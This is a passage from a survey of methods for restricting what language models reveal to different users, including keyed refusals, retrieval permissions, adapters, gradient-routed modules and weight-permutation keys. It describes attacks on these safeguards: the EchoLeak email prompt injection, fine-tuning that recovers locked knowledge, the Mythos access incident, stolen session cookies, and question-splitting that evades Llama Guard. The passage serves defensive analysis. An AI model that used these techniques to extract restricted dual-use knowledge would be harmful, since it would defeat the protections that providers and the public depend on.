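The hierarchy is fixed during fine-tuning. If a payroll clerk changes jobs, the company can change the role it attaches to her requests. If the company creates a new role or changes what managers may see, it may have to train the model again. Almheiri and colleagues did not study such changes.

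Larger models also have trouble with access rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules interacted. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes labelling both users and information with permissions and training the model to reason about those permissions before it responds.

*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give each user as much detail as they are entitled to, instead of only answering or refusing. Asked about quarterly results, the model should give an analyst the revenue trend, and an executive the profit targets and takeover plans as well. The method uses reinforcement learning, with another language model judging whether each answer has the right level of detail. Answers that leak a restricted fact, even reworded or rounded, receive a penalty. On business and clinical records, 53–90%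 of answers disclosed an appropriate amount, against 7–51% for the other methods tested.

The restricted facts in this work are in the prompt rather than the weights, so a retrieval program could have withheld them, as a database does. Srivastav and colleagues reply that large organisations have millions of documents that mix restricted and unrestricted facts, and that labelling every passage is impractical. That may be true of old emails and reports, but not of a salary table, which already separates its facts into rows.

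### Models that "pretend to forget"

SudoLM withholds knowledge unless a key is present. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite approach, in which the model answers normally unless the prompt contains a marker naming something to withhold. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if the marker names Paris, but "Paris" if it names Japan. They call this in-context knowledge unlearning and suggest that a company could use it when an outside consultant logs in.

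The training loss has two parts. With u as the marked item, q as the question and r as the correct answer, they are

- L_forget = −Σ log P(“forgot” | u, q), when the question asks for the marked item
- L_retain = −Σ log P(r | u, q), when it asks for something else

Takashiro and colleagues trained on TOFU's questions about real authors, which are separate from the questions about invented authors that Liu and colleagues used. They tested on held-out questions about real authors and on general facts about the world.

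| Model | Authors: withheld when marked | Authors: other questions answered | World facts: withheld when marked | World facts: other questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 80% | 92% | 43% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 80% | 90% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 75% | 46% | 74% |

The scores on the author questions are all multiples of five, which suggests a test of only about 20 questions. On the larger set of world facts, Mistral released more than half of what it should have withheld, and the Llama models answered fewer than half of the questions they should have answered.

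Takashiro and colleagues base the title's claim that models "pretend to forget" on results from the logit lens, a technique that converts the representation at each layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appears in the middle layers and "forgot" takes over only at the last one, so the model has retrieved the answer and then replaced it.

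Their averages are harder to interpret. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, they found almost no trace of the answers with the lens, and they describe this as more aggressive forgetting. But this training leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so whatever those layers held must still be there. Finding nothing with the lens is therefore poor evidence of erasure.

With this design, if a bug drops the marker, the model discloses everything, whereas a SudoLM without its key is supposed to refuse. The key therefore follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default more closely. The marker in the Paris example also contains the answer to be withheld, so to protect a home address this way, the service might have to put the address in every prompt.

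### Why the lock is weak

In SudoLM, the key is ordinary input that changes the probabilities of the next tokens, as any other text in the prompt does. The whole network runs whether or not the key is there, whereas a conventional login program compares a password with a stored value and stops if they differ. Text other than the key might change the probabilities in the same direction, which is how jailbreaks work against refusal training.

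The key is also easy to copy. If an approved virologist posts it online, anyone who reads the post can use it to get the same access. SudoLM has a single key for all its users, fixed during training, so revoking one person's access means training the model to accept a new key and sending that key to all the other users.

An attacker with the weights doesn't need the key, because the weights still contain the knowledge and fine-tuning can teach the model to disclose it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered abilities without the password. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, say SudoLM has the same weakness because its credential is also part of the input, and they propose a key that rearranges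 the weights instead. Publishing a SudoLM's weights therefore risks making its privileged knowledge public.

### When the service inserts the key

The design makes more sense if the provider keeps the weights and users never see the key. After the usual account check, the service adds the key to the system prompt only if the user has approval. She can't share a key she has never seen, but she might get the model to repeat its instructions, so the service should also block the key from appearing in answers. The provider can revoke her access by changing her account, without changing the model.

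Several later designs assume this arrangement. Srivastav and colleagues have the system set the role and treat authentication as a separate problem. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) lets either the service supply the role or the user type a key, and describes the result as access control rather than cryptographic secrecy.

Saha and colleagues hide the credential in the wording of the question. They divide less common words at random into two groups. After the service authenticates a user, a small model rewrites her question, favouring words from one group if she is approved and from the other if she isn't. The main model learns to answer questions written in the approved style and to refuse restricted questions written in the other. Because the service rewrites every question, a user gains little by imitating the approved style.

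With this method, GPT-4o refused all the MedQA questions from unapproved users, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and answered 95% of those from approved users. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini refused only 64% of the questions from unapproved users. On a separate set of legal questions, GPT-4o wrongly refused approved users 15% of the time.

Saha and colleagues offer the method as an additional layer of security, which seems the right use for all methods of this kind. A provider of virology advice could put such a model behind its account checks and classifiers. A main model trained to check for approval might catch some of the ciphered requests that a small classifier misses, though these experiments don't establish that it would. Even the best role-aware models grant access to unauthorized colleagues too often to protect salary data, so the payroll database's permissions remain the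 better control.

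## Keeping restricted knowledge in a part that can be detached

A payroll database can show a manager her team's salaries and hide everybody else's because each salary has its own row. A language model could work similarly if its restricted knowledge sat in a separate part that the provider could attach for some users and leave out for others. The provider could also erase the knowledge by deleting every copy of that part, as long as the rest of the model hasn't learned that knowledge too.

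With refusal training or a credential in the prompt, the full model runs for everyone, but if the part holding the restricted knowledge isn't running, a jailbreak can extract much less. The simplest detachable part is a collection of documents. Researchers have also made detachable parts from small sets of weights trained after pre-training and from chosen weights inside the model itself.

### Documents outside the weights

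A company can keep its salary table out of training altogether and let the assistant look up the figures. In permission-aware retrieval, each passage in the document store carries the access list of the file it came from. When a payroll clerk asks a question, the service takes her identity from her login. If P is the set of all passages and A(p) is the set of people who may read passage p, the retrieval program searches only

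- P(u) = { p in P : u is in A(p) }

for this user u, and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. A program that searched all of P and discarded forbidden passages afterwards would sometimes have nothing left to give the model. The user might then guess from the empty result that a relevant document exists.

The weights don't contain the salaries, so the company can revoke the clerk's access by editing a list. It can erase a salary by deleting the file and its copy in the search index. Both depend on an up-to-date index and sensible permissions. If somebody shared a personnel folder with the whole company by mistake, an assistant that searches everything will probably find it sooner than a curious colleague would.

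Correct permissions also don't always prevent leaks. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the retrieval program could put that email into the prompt next to confidential material, and the model could then send some of that material to the outsider's server. The employee was entitled to read everything in the prompt, so the permission checks had worked as designed. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

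*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier work on retrieval did not explicitly measure how well such access controls work. The definitions it proposes cover retrieval, but the paper concentrates on a harder case, in which the company has already fine-tuned the model on restricted data.

### One adapter for each body of data

Fine-tuning lets a model absorb far more material than fits into a prompt, but it normally puts that material into weights that serve everyone. An adapter avoids this by storing what the model learns in a small separate file. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the developer freezes a matrix of weights W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to it:

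- W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides a data collection among such adapters. For each question, a retrieval step selects which adapters to combine from those the user may access. Deletion takes fairly little computation, because the company can discard the adapter trained on a document and train a new one on the other documents in that group, without changing the base model.

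Jayaraman and colleagues define the idea formally. They define a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials. The service authenticates a user, looks up the domains she can access and attaches the list to each of her questions, so she can't change it. Access control is correct if every answer comes only from the base model and weights trained on those domains. Their methods meet this condition because the service never activates adapters trained on other domains for her.

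They regard access control as something a system either achieves or doesn't, and reject guarantees that only make a leak unlikely. But their guarantee is about where an answer comes from, so a user could still deduce a colleague's salary from averages she is allowed to see, or get a fact that the base model learned from the web.

Many users have access to more than one domain, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of serving them. Activate switches on all of a user's adapters and averages their effects, but the adapters interfere with one another, and performance collapsed with more than two. Merge combines the adapters into one beforehand. With more than two domains it performed better than Activate, but its quality still fell as the number grew. Union trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination of domains. It worked best, but covering every combination of ten domains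 would take 1,023 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect companies would need far fewer.

To check an installation, an auditor asks the same question twice, as two users who have no domains in common. The access advantage is the average difference in score:

- access advantage = E[ s(q, own domains) − s(q, other domains) ]

Here q is a question about the material that only one of the users may access, and s scores the result between 0 and 1. One version, the Utility Gap Index, measures the quality of the answers. Another, the Domain Distinguishability Index, measures how well the auditor can tell from the model's predictions which texts the active adapter learned from.

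In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets, the auditor could nearly always tell, but the gap in quality varied much more. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions in ten domains, the gap in accuracy reached about 0.50 when each user had one domain. When each user had two domains, Llama's gap was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the quality gap was close to zero. Jayaraman and colleagues had split this dataset into artificial domains with similar content, so a user with the wrong adapter got answers about as good as a user with the right one. They prefer the distinguishability index because it still detects that the correct adapter is active. That is useful for finding bugs, but a provider that wants to keep a subject from some users should look at the quality gap, because a user whose adapter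 is off can still get equally good answers from the rest of the model.

Adapters are a clumsy way to protect a salary table. Each employee would need one for her own row, each manager one for her team, and the payroll office one for the whole table. A single pay rise would require retraining every adapter that covers it. Adapters are better suited to large collections of documents with a few stable audiences.

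### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

A model learns virology during pre-training, from papers and web pages scattered through the data. Gradient routing tries to collect such a subject in one place while the model learns it. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights after each example, according to how the loss would change with each one (the gradient). Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the update to weight θ_j after example z is

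- θ_j ← θ_j − η · m_j(z) · ∂L(z)/∂θ_j

where η sets the size of the step. The mask m_j(z) is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. A developer could let virology papers change only a reserved group of weights. The whole model would still process each paper, so its general English and chemistry would help predict the next word, but only the reserved weights would learn from it. The developer could delete them after training.

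This works even when only some of the relevant examples are labelled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from the word "California" to the weights that feed one number in its internal representations. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not confined what the model learned from those words. They call this effect absorption. Once a model has learned to store a subject in one place from labelled examples, it tends to store what it learns from related unlabelled examples there too.

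They also trained a very small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons, directed the learning from words in those stories into these neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the stories had labels, this removed the topic better than data filtering did.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and called it selective gradient masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues had blocked the training signal on its way back through certain layers, which also distorted the updates to other weights and let some information through. SGTM masks the weight updates themselves, in every layer. There are three rules:

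- A document with a biology label changes only the reserved weights.
- A document with a label for another subject changes only the other weights. The model processes it with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to manage without them.
- A document without a label can change all the weights.

They tested this with a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons that process each word separately.

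Setting the reserved weights to zero made the model worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles. It was even worse at biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, yet it kept more knowledge of the last three subjects. The method needed 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched an unfiltered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350, and the model whose training data left out only the biology articles needed 325. Those 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data, so any biology left in the SGTM model saved an attacker little training.

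They also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the other weights. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, whereas with data filtering, the model trains normally on all the text that the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

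### GRAM's core and modules

SGTM produces two versions of a model from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without. A provider with separate programmes for biologists and security specialists needs more than two versions. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues introduced in July 2026, has a separate compartment for each restricted subject.

The neurons that process each word separately form a block in each layer called the MLP. GRAM has a large core MLP, which is always on, and a small auxiliary module next to it for each restricted subject. The output of the block is

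- h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the representation that enters the block, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A capability profile is a choice of switches. For an approved virologist the provider sets the virology switch to 1, and for a member of the public it sets all of them to 0.

The developer first labels the training data by subject. What the model learns from a batch, the group of examples it processes in one step, then depends on the label:

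- In a virology batch, the core and the virology module are on. The module always learns. The core and the other shared weights learn with probability p_as.
- In a general batch, the core is on and always learns. With probability p_cr, one module picked at random is also on and learns too.

All other modules stay off and don't change. Without the random activations in general batches, the core would work well alone but worse with a module attached.

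The developer therefore chooses how strictly to isolate a subject by setting p_as. Virology batches never change the shared weights when p_as is 0 and always change them when it is 1. The higher setting makes the shared weights better at related subjects but leaves more virology knowledge in them.

### What GRAM's scores mean

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data as a baseline and fit a curve L_i(s) to its loss on subject i after s training steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any given loss. For a model M,

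- CR(M, i) = L_i⁻¹(loss of M on i) / L_i⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on i)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If GRAM without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps, its ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be about 1 for knowledge the user is entitled to and as low as possible for the rest.

A model that was never trained on a virology paper can still predict much of one from its general knowledge of English and science, so even perfect filtering gives a ratio well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge. The most informative comparison is between GRAM and a model trained on filtered data.

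The first comparison used a 26-million-parameter model and two million short children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. In one story, a boy hears a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small alien when the module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots when it was off.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
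|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning by entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of data filtering in every column. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed stories brought the unlearned model almost back to the baseline.

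These GRAM results used a p_as of 0.3. When Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0, the removed topics scored 0.69, and 0.78 after fine-tuning, but the retained topics fell to 0.88. With p_as at 1, the removed topics scored 0.89, and 0.97 after fine-tuning, which is little better than unlearning.

For real dual-use subjects the setting was 0.5, so about half the virology batches also changed the shared weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes those weights as frozen during such batches, which is strictly true only at 0. This matters to anyone who wants proof of erasure, because this GRAM model's shared weights, unlike a filtered model's, were trained on virology papers. Its training record therefore can't provide that proof, and only tests can show how little virology is left in those weights.

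### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

In the realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared five profiles, one with none of these subjects and four with one subject each. On average, GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models on the general data and the retained subjects, and about as badly on the removed ones.

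They then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM again resisted about as well as filtering, while the fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of entropy maximisation. This attack was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say that even filtered models should partly recover if an attacker has substantially more data or computing power.

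The pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects and recovered less under fine-tuning, although they were trained on more data and fine-tuned on the same amount. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run.

Compute ratios compare each model with a baseline of its own size, and Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A provider deciding whether the public version could help someone make a weapon has to consider its absolute ability.

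### The cost of serving many profiles

The main argument for GRAM is that it costs less than training a separate filtered model for each audience. A provider that could afford those models would have little need for modules. The methods compare as follows in the test with five profiles.

| Method | Training compute, relative to one ordinary run | What the provider has to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 times | Five models |
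| Unlearning by entropy maximisation | 1 times | Five models |
| Fully fine-tuning copies of a filtered model | 1 times | Five models |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 1 times | One model and four adapters |
| GRAM | 1 times | One model and four modules |

Each GRAM module has about 49 million parameters, so the four together add roughly a quarter to a model of 800 million. A request uses the core and only those modules that are turned on, and requests from the public use the core alone.

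Four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. Profiles that combine modules are useful only if the modules work together, and GRAM never trains with more than one on. Roland and colleagues found that virology performance was as good with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. LoRA adapters interfered with each other when several were active, as Jayaraman and colleagues had also found. On the children's stories, GRAM also worked with 20 modules, although it removed topics somewhat less completely than with four.

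When all the documents had labels and each user needed only one restricted subject, LoRA adapters on a filtered model did about as well as GRAM. The adapters may be more practical in this case, since many developers already use them.

The difference is larger when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data for a model of 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled documents as general text, so the shared weights learned virology from them. GRAM processed these documents with all its modules on and updated both the shared weights and the modules. With its modules removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, while the other two methods each scored 0.85. On general data, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

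They attribute this to absorption but have not tested this directly. They also dropped the labels without regard to content. A real classifier would more often miss unusual documents, such as a virology protocol that avoids the field's usual vocabulary, and those might be the least likely to end up in the virology module. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

### What stands between GRAM and a real product

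Like filtering, GRAM can't separate subjects that depend on each other. Knowledge that serves both vaccine designers and attackers will be in one module, and a user gets all of it or none. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Unlearning also does more harm to other knowledge when that knowledge is mixed with what is being removed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this by varying the fraction of training steps that use SGTM, which produces models whose biology is more or less mixed with the rest.

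A commercial assistant also goes through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether GRAM's separation survives either stage, and they say these stages could strengthen or erode it. For example, if approved virologists wrote some of the training dialogues, the developer would have to stop the core from learning virology from their answers. All the published scores measure text prediction, so nobody has shown how well a GRAM model without its virology module would answer a virologist's questions.

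The method is also easy to implement incorrectly. Developers usually add up the gradients from several small batches before they update a large model. With GRAM, they have to keep the gradients for different modules separate. In a model of 200 million parameters, mixing them lowered the score on retained subjects from 1.11 to 0.75. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

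Shilov and colleagues also expect that models with a deleted compartment, like filtered models, could still use dangerous material in the prompt.

GRAM isolates whole fields of knowledge, whereas the home address is a single fact. Roland and colleagues point to concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts, so far at one model size. For an address, the developer would delete its compartment before anyone used the model.

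### A key that rearranges the weights

A developer can publish a GRAM model's core and withhold the modules, but approved users can't run the full model on their own computers unless the developer sends them the modules. El Feghali and colleagues wanted a single published file that works for both the public and approved users. In their Tiered Language Models, from June 2026, the file contains the restricted knowledge, but the model can use it only after some of the weights are reordered with a secret key.

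The key K is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two neurons in different layers. Together the swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. The public runs the published weights, θ, and approved users run C_K(θ), the same weights after the swaps in K are applied.

Rearranging the weights of an ordinary model would wreck it, so the developer has to train for both arrangements from the beginning. Call the movable weights S. Training has two stages:

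1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The weights in S learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the other weights learn from both. The public arrangement therefore comes to rely less on S.
2. The developer freezes everything except S and trains the keyed arrangement on the private data.

The second stage could still disturb the public model, because both arrangements contain S. El Feghali and colleagues therefore minimise

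- L = L_private + β · R

where L_private is the loss of the keyed model on the private data, and R measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have moved from what they were after the first stage. The factor β sets how heavily such movement counts.

The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The smaller one learned 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. It recalled all 400 exactly with the key and none without it. The larger one learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while its public arrangement got no better at the language. Training the keyed arrangement in only one step out of 20 limited the additional computation to about 5%.

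The next test gave an attacker half the biographies but no key. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public model on this half and asked it about the rest. After 100 passes through the data, it recalled none of the other biographies, just like a model that had never learned any. The reasoning is the same as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

An attacker might also have part of the key. Recall stayed near zero when the testers applied up to 90% of the swaps, and rose steeply beyond that. This is encouraging, but they applied random portions of the correct key and did not simulate an attacker searching for the missing swaps. An attacker could try swaps one at a time and keep those that improve the model's predictions even slightly. A test of exact recall might not detect such small improvements.

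The published weights give such a search a starting point, because the movable weights differ in size from the others after training on private data. A simple detector identified them with an F1 score of about 54%, a measure that combines precision and recall. Knowing which weights are movable doesn't reveal which to swap with which. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof that finding the key is hard, and they list structured searches for it among the attacks they have not tried.

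### Missing from the public copy, or locked inside it

A downloaded copy of GRAM's core without the virology module should be about as poor at virology as a filtered model, even if someone else later leaks a module. A downloaded Tiered Language Model already contains the private knowledge, and its holder needs only the key to unlock it. If the key leaks, the developer can't change which key the downloaded copies respond to.

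Destroying the key to a Tiered Language Model has no guarantee comparable to that of cryptographic erasure, because the key is a secret arrangement of weights and cryptographic erasure depends on strong encryption. The model would therefore be a poor place to keep information that nobody needs to unlock, such as a home address.

The keys also allow fewer profiles than GRAM's switches. El Feghali and colleagues built a model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, in which each higher tier includes everything below it. This suits organisations with levels of clearance, but not a provider serving both virologists and penetration testers, because whichever group had the higher tier would also get the other's material. GRAM's switches are independent, so the provider can give each group only its own subject.

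El Feghali and colleagues argue for their design on the grounds that a key is much smaller than an adapter. They estimate that a model with 100 billion parameters would need a 266 KiB key, compared with a 1.9 GiB LoRA adapter of similar ability. But a laboratory that can run such a model can easily download 1.9 GiB. A developer could also publish the adapter or module as an encrypted file next to the open weights. The key would then be only 32 bytes, and a well-studied cipher would provide the protection, although each approved laboratory would still have an unlocked copy.

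## Which threats each approach addresses

A provider can erase a piece of knowledge, suppress it for everyone, restrict it with accounts and classifiers, or keep it in a part of the model attached only for entitled users. Whether each approach works depends on the attacker. The table separates data filtering from unlearning where their results differ.

| Attacker | Erasure | Suppression for all | Restriction by the service | Detachable part |
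|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user who can only send prompts | Filtering works; some unlearned models answer reworded questions | Works except against jailbreaks | Works except against jailbreaks | Works about as well as filtering |
| Customer who can fine-tune the model | Filtering mostly works; unlearning usually fails | Refusal training fails; outside classifiers may work | Outside classifiers may work | Mostly works if the part is off |
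| Someone who holds the weights | Filtering mostly works; unlearning usually fails | Fails | Fails | Mostly works unless they also have the part or its key |
| Impostor with an entitled user's credential | Works, because no account gets the knowledge | A credential gives no advantage | Fails | Fails |
| Entitled user who passes answers on | Works, because nobody is entitled | Works, because nobody is entitled | Fails, though logs may help | Fails, though logs may help |
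| Someone who splits a harmful question | Works only if the smaller answers are gone too | Often fails | Works if the smaller answers are also restricted | Works if the smaller answers are in the part |
| Someone who resupplies the knowledge | Fails without a filter | Filters may catch the material | Filters may catch the material | Fails without a filter |
| Insider at the provider | Works if no copies survive | Fails | Fails | Fails if the insider can attach the part |

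### Prompts, fine-tuning and copied weights

An anonymous user who can only send text has the fewest options. If the developer filtered virology out of the training data, no prompt can extract what the model never learned. Suppression and restriction by the service depend on recognising the question or the answer. They are about equally strong against someone without a credential, because that person faces the same kind of classifier in both cases. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add that developers have to retune refusals and classifiers for every release, so an attack that failed on one model may work on the next.

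If the provider switches a model's detachable parts on or off according to the user's account before she asks a question, it doesn't have to recognise dangerous questions. In Wybitul's theoretical version, the model switches on its own virology module when needed, and an outside program then checks whether the user is authorised. An attacker might disguise a question so well that the module stays off, but the model would have to answer without the module's knowledge.

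A customer who can fine-tune a model through the provider's service can remove its refusal training and, in most tests, bring back unlearned knowledge. Models trained on filtered data withstand such fine-tuning much longer. A classifier outside the model still checks the answers, although the customer could train the model to write in a form the classifier can't recognize. The provider also sees the training data the customer uploads, so it can reject a file full of virology. If the model has a detachable virology module, the provider can leave it off throughout fine-tuning.

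Restriction by the service fails completely against someone who holds the weights, because they can run the model without the accounts, classifiers and logs. The only protection left is what the developer did to the weights. Putting restricted knowledge in a detachable module, such as one for virology, protects a published model better than a stolen one. The developer can leave the module out of the published file, but a provider that serves approved laboratories needs it on its servers, where a thief can take it with the rest of the model.

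Tiered Language Models, in which a secret key rearranges some of the weights, have a similar problem. Even if the developer guards the key well, an approved laboratory that uses the model has the rearranged weights on its computers, and anyone who copies these weights doesn't need the key. Running the rearranged version on separate machines that fewer people can reach would make it harder to steal.

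### Stolen credentials and the Mythos case

An impostor uses an entitled user's credential, or access that the provider gave somebody for another purpose. Someone seems to have used the second kind of access in April 2026 to reach Claude Mythos Preview, the Project Glasswing model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's computing environment. It had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

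Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarised the report for Fortune in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member of the group was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic. Using that person's access, the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The location was a web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group was reportedly still using the model when Bloomberg published, though not for cyberattacks.

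Anthropic's statement to CBS confirmed the investigation but not these details. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the full scope of the access was unclear.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the access controls failed at authorisation. The contractor probably had a valid login, but apparently nothing checked whether that login was entitled to this model. The group didn't need a jailbreak or a copy of the weights. A hidden web address is weak protection because it works for anyone who guesses it. Erasing the model's cybersecurity skills would have made the intrusion much less serious, but it would also have removed those skills for the defenders Anthropic wanted to help. Anthropic could have given the vendor a version without them, provided the vendor's work didn't require them.

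David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune he wasn't surprised. He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said China must already have breached the model, but his only argument was that a random online group had done so.

Attackers also steal ordinary users' accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic began locking users out of Claude because malware had compromised their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains why two-factor login didn't help. After a user logs in, her browser keeps a session cookie, a small piece of data that saves her from entering her password on every page. An attacker who copies the cookie can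 continue her session without a password or second factor. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions and refunded charges. But if the malware stays on the computer, the attacker can copy the new cookie after the next login.

These attackers apparently wanted free use of Claude rather than restricted knowledge. But a cookie stolen from an approved virologist's computer could give an attacker her access. Engadget also cites findings by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 about services that pool stolen credentials and resell access cheaply, so an impostor may be able to buy access instead of stealing it. A provider could reduce the risk by asking for fresh proof of identity before giving restricted answers, or by accepting a session only from the device on which it began.

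### Entitled users who share what they learn

Stricter identity checks don't stop an entitled user from passing answers on, because her credential is valid and she is who she claims to be. Keeping the restricted knowledge in a detachable part of the model doesn't stop her either, since the provider attaches that part for her. The provider can only deter her, by keeping logs and threatening to withdraw her access.

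How well query logs expose an entitled user who leaks information depends on how much she has to pass on. A colleague's salary is a single number. A payroll clerk can look it up as part of her job and mention it over lunch, and the log shows only a normal query. Expertise in virology doesn't fit into one answer, so a dishonest virologist would have to pass on many answers or keep relaying somebody else's questions. The logs would contain these exchanges, although a reviewer would still have to distinguish them from her own work.

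### Splitting a harmful question

An attacker can also ask only questions that look harmless and work out the harmful answer from the replies. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this a decomposition attack. They argue that safety tests usually measure only whether an attacker can make a model produce a forbidden output. An attacker can make progress towards a harmful answer without ever getting such an output.

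They automated the attack to measure this. A small model breaks a forbidden question into smaller ones, sends them to a larger model protected by filters, and combines the replies. They then compare the small model's confidence in the correct answer before and after:

- leakage = p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer on its own, and p_after is the probability after the attack. The score compares the two because the small model may already have been able to answer correctly. Because the score is also multiplied by p_after, a rise from 10% to 90% scores much higher than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 81% scores about 0.95.

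Glukhov and colleagues compared splitting with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, on biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 also checked every question sent to the larger model and every answer it gave. The table gives the average leakage.

| Attacker's model | Biology: splitting | Biology: jailbreak | Chemistry: splitting | Chemistry: jailbreak |
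|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Splitting questions got more information in every comparison, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. When the Llama model split biology questions, the classifier raised about three flags per hundred attacks, and an attack typically took six exchanges. A provider that looks for accounts with many flags would rarely notice this attacker.

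The questions were multiple-choice, so the attacker only had to recognise the correct answer, which is easier than working out a laboratory method. The classifier also judged each exchange separately. A provider that reviews a whole conversation, or every question from an account, should be more likely to recognise the questions' overall purpose.
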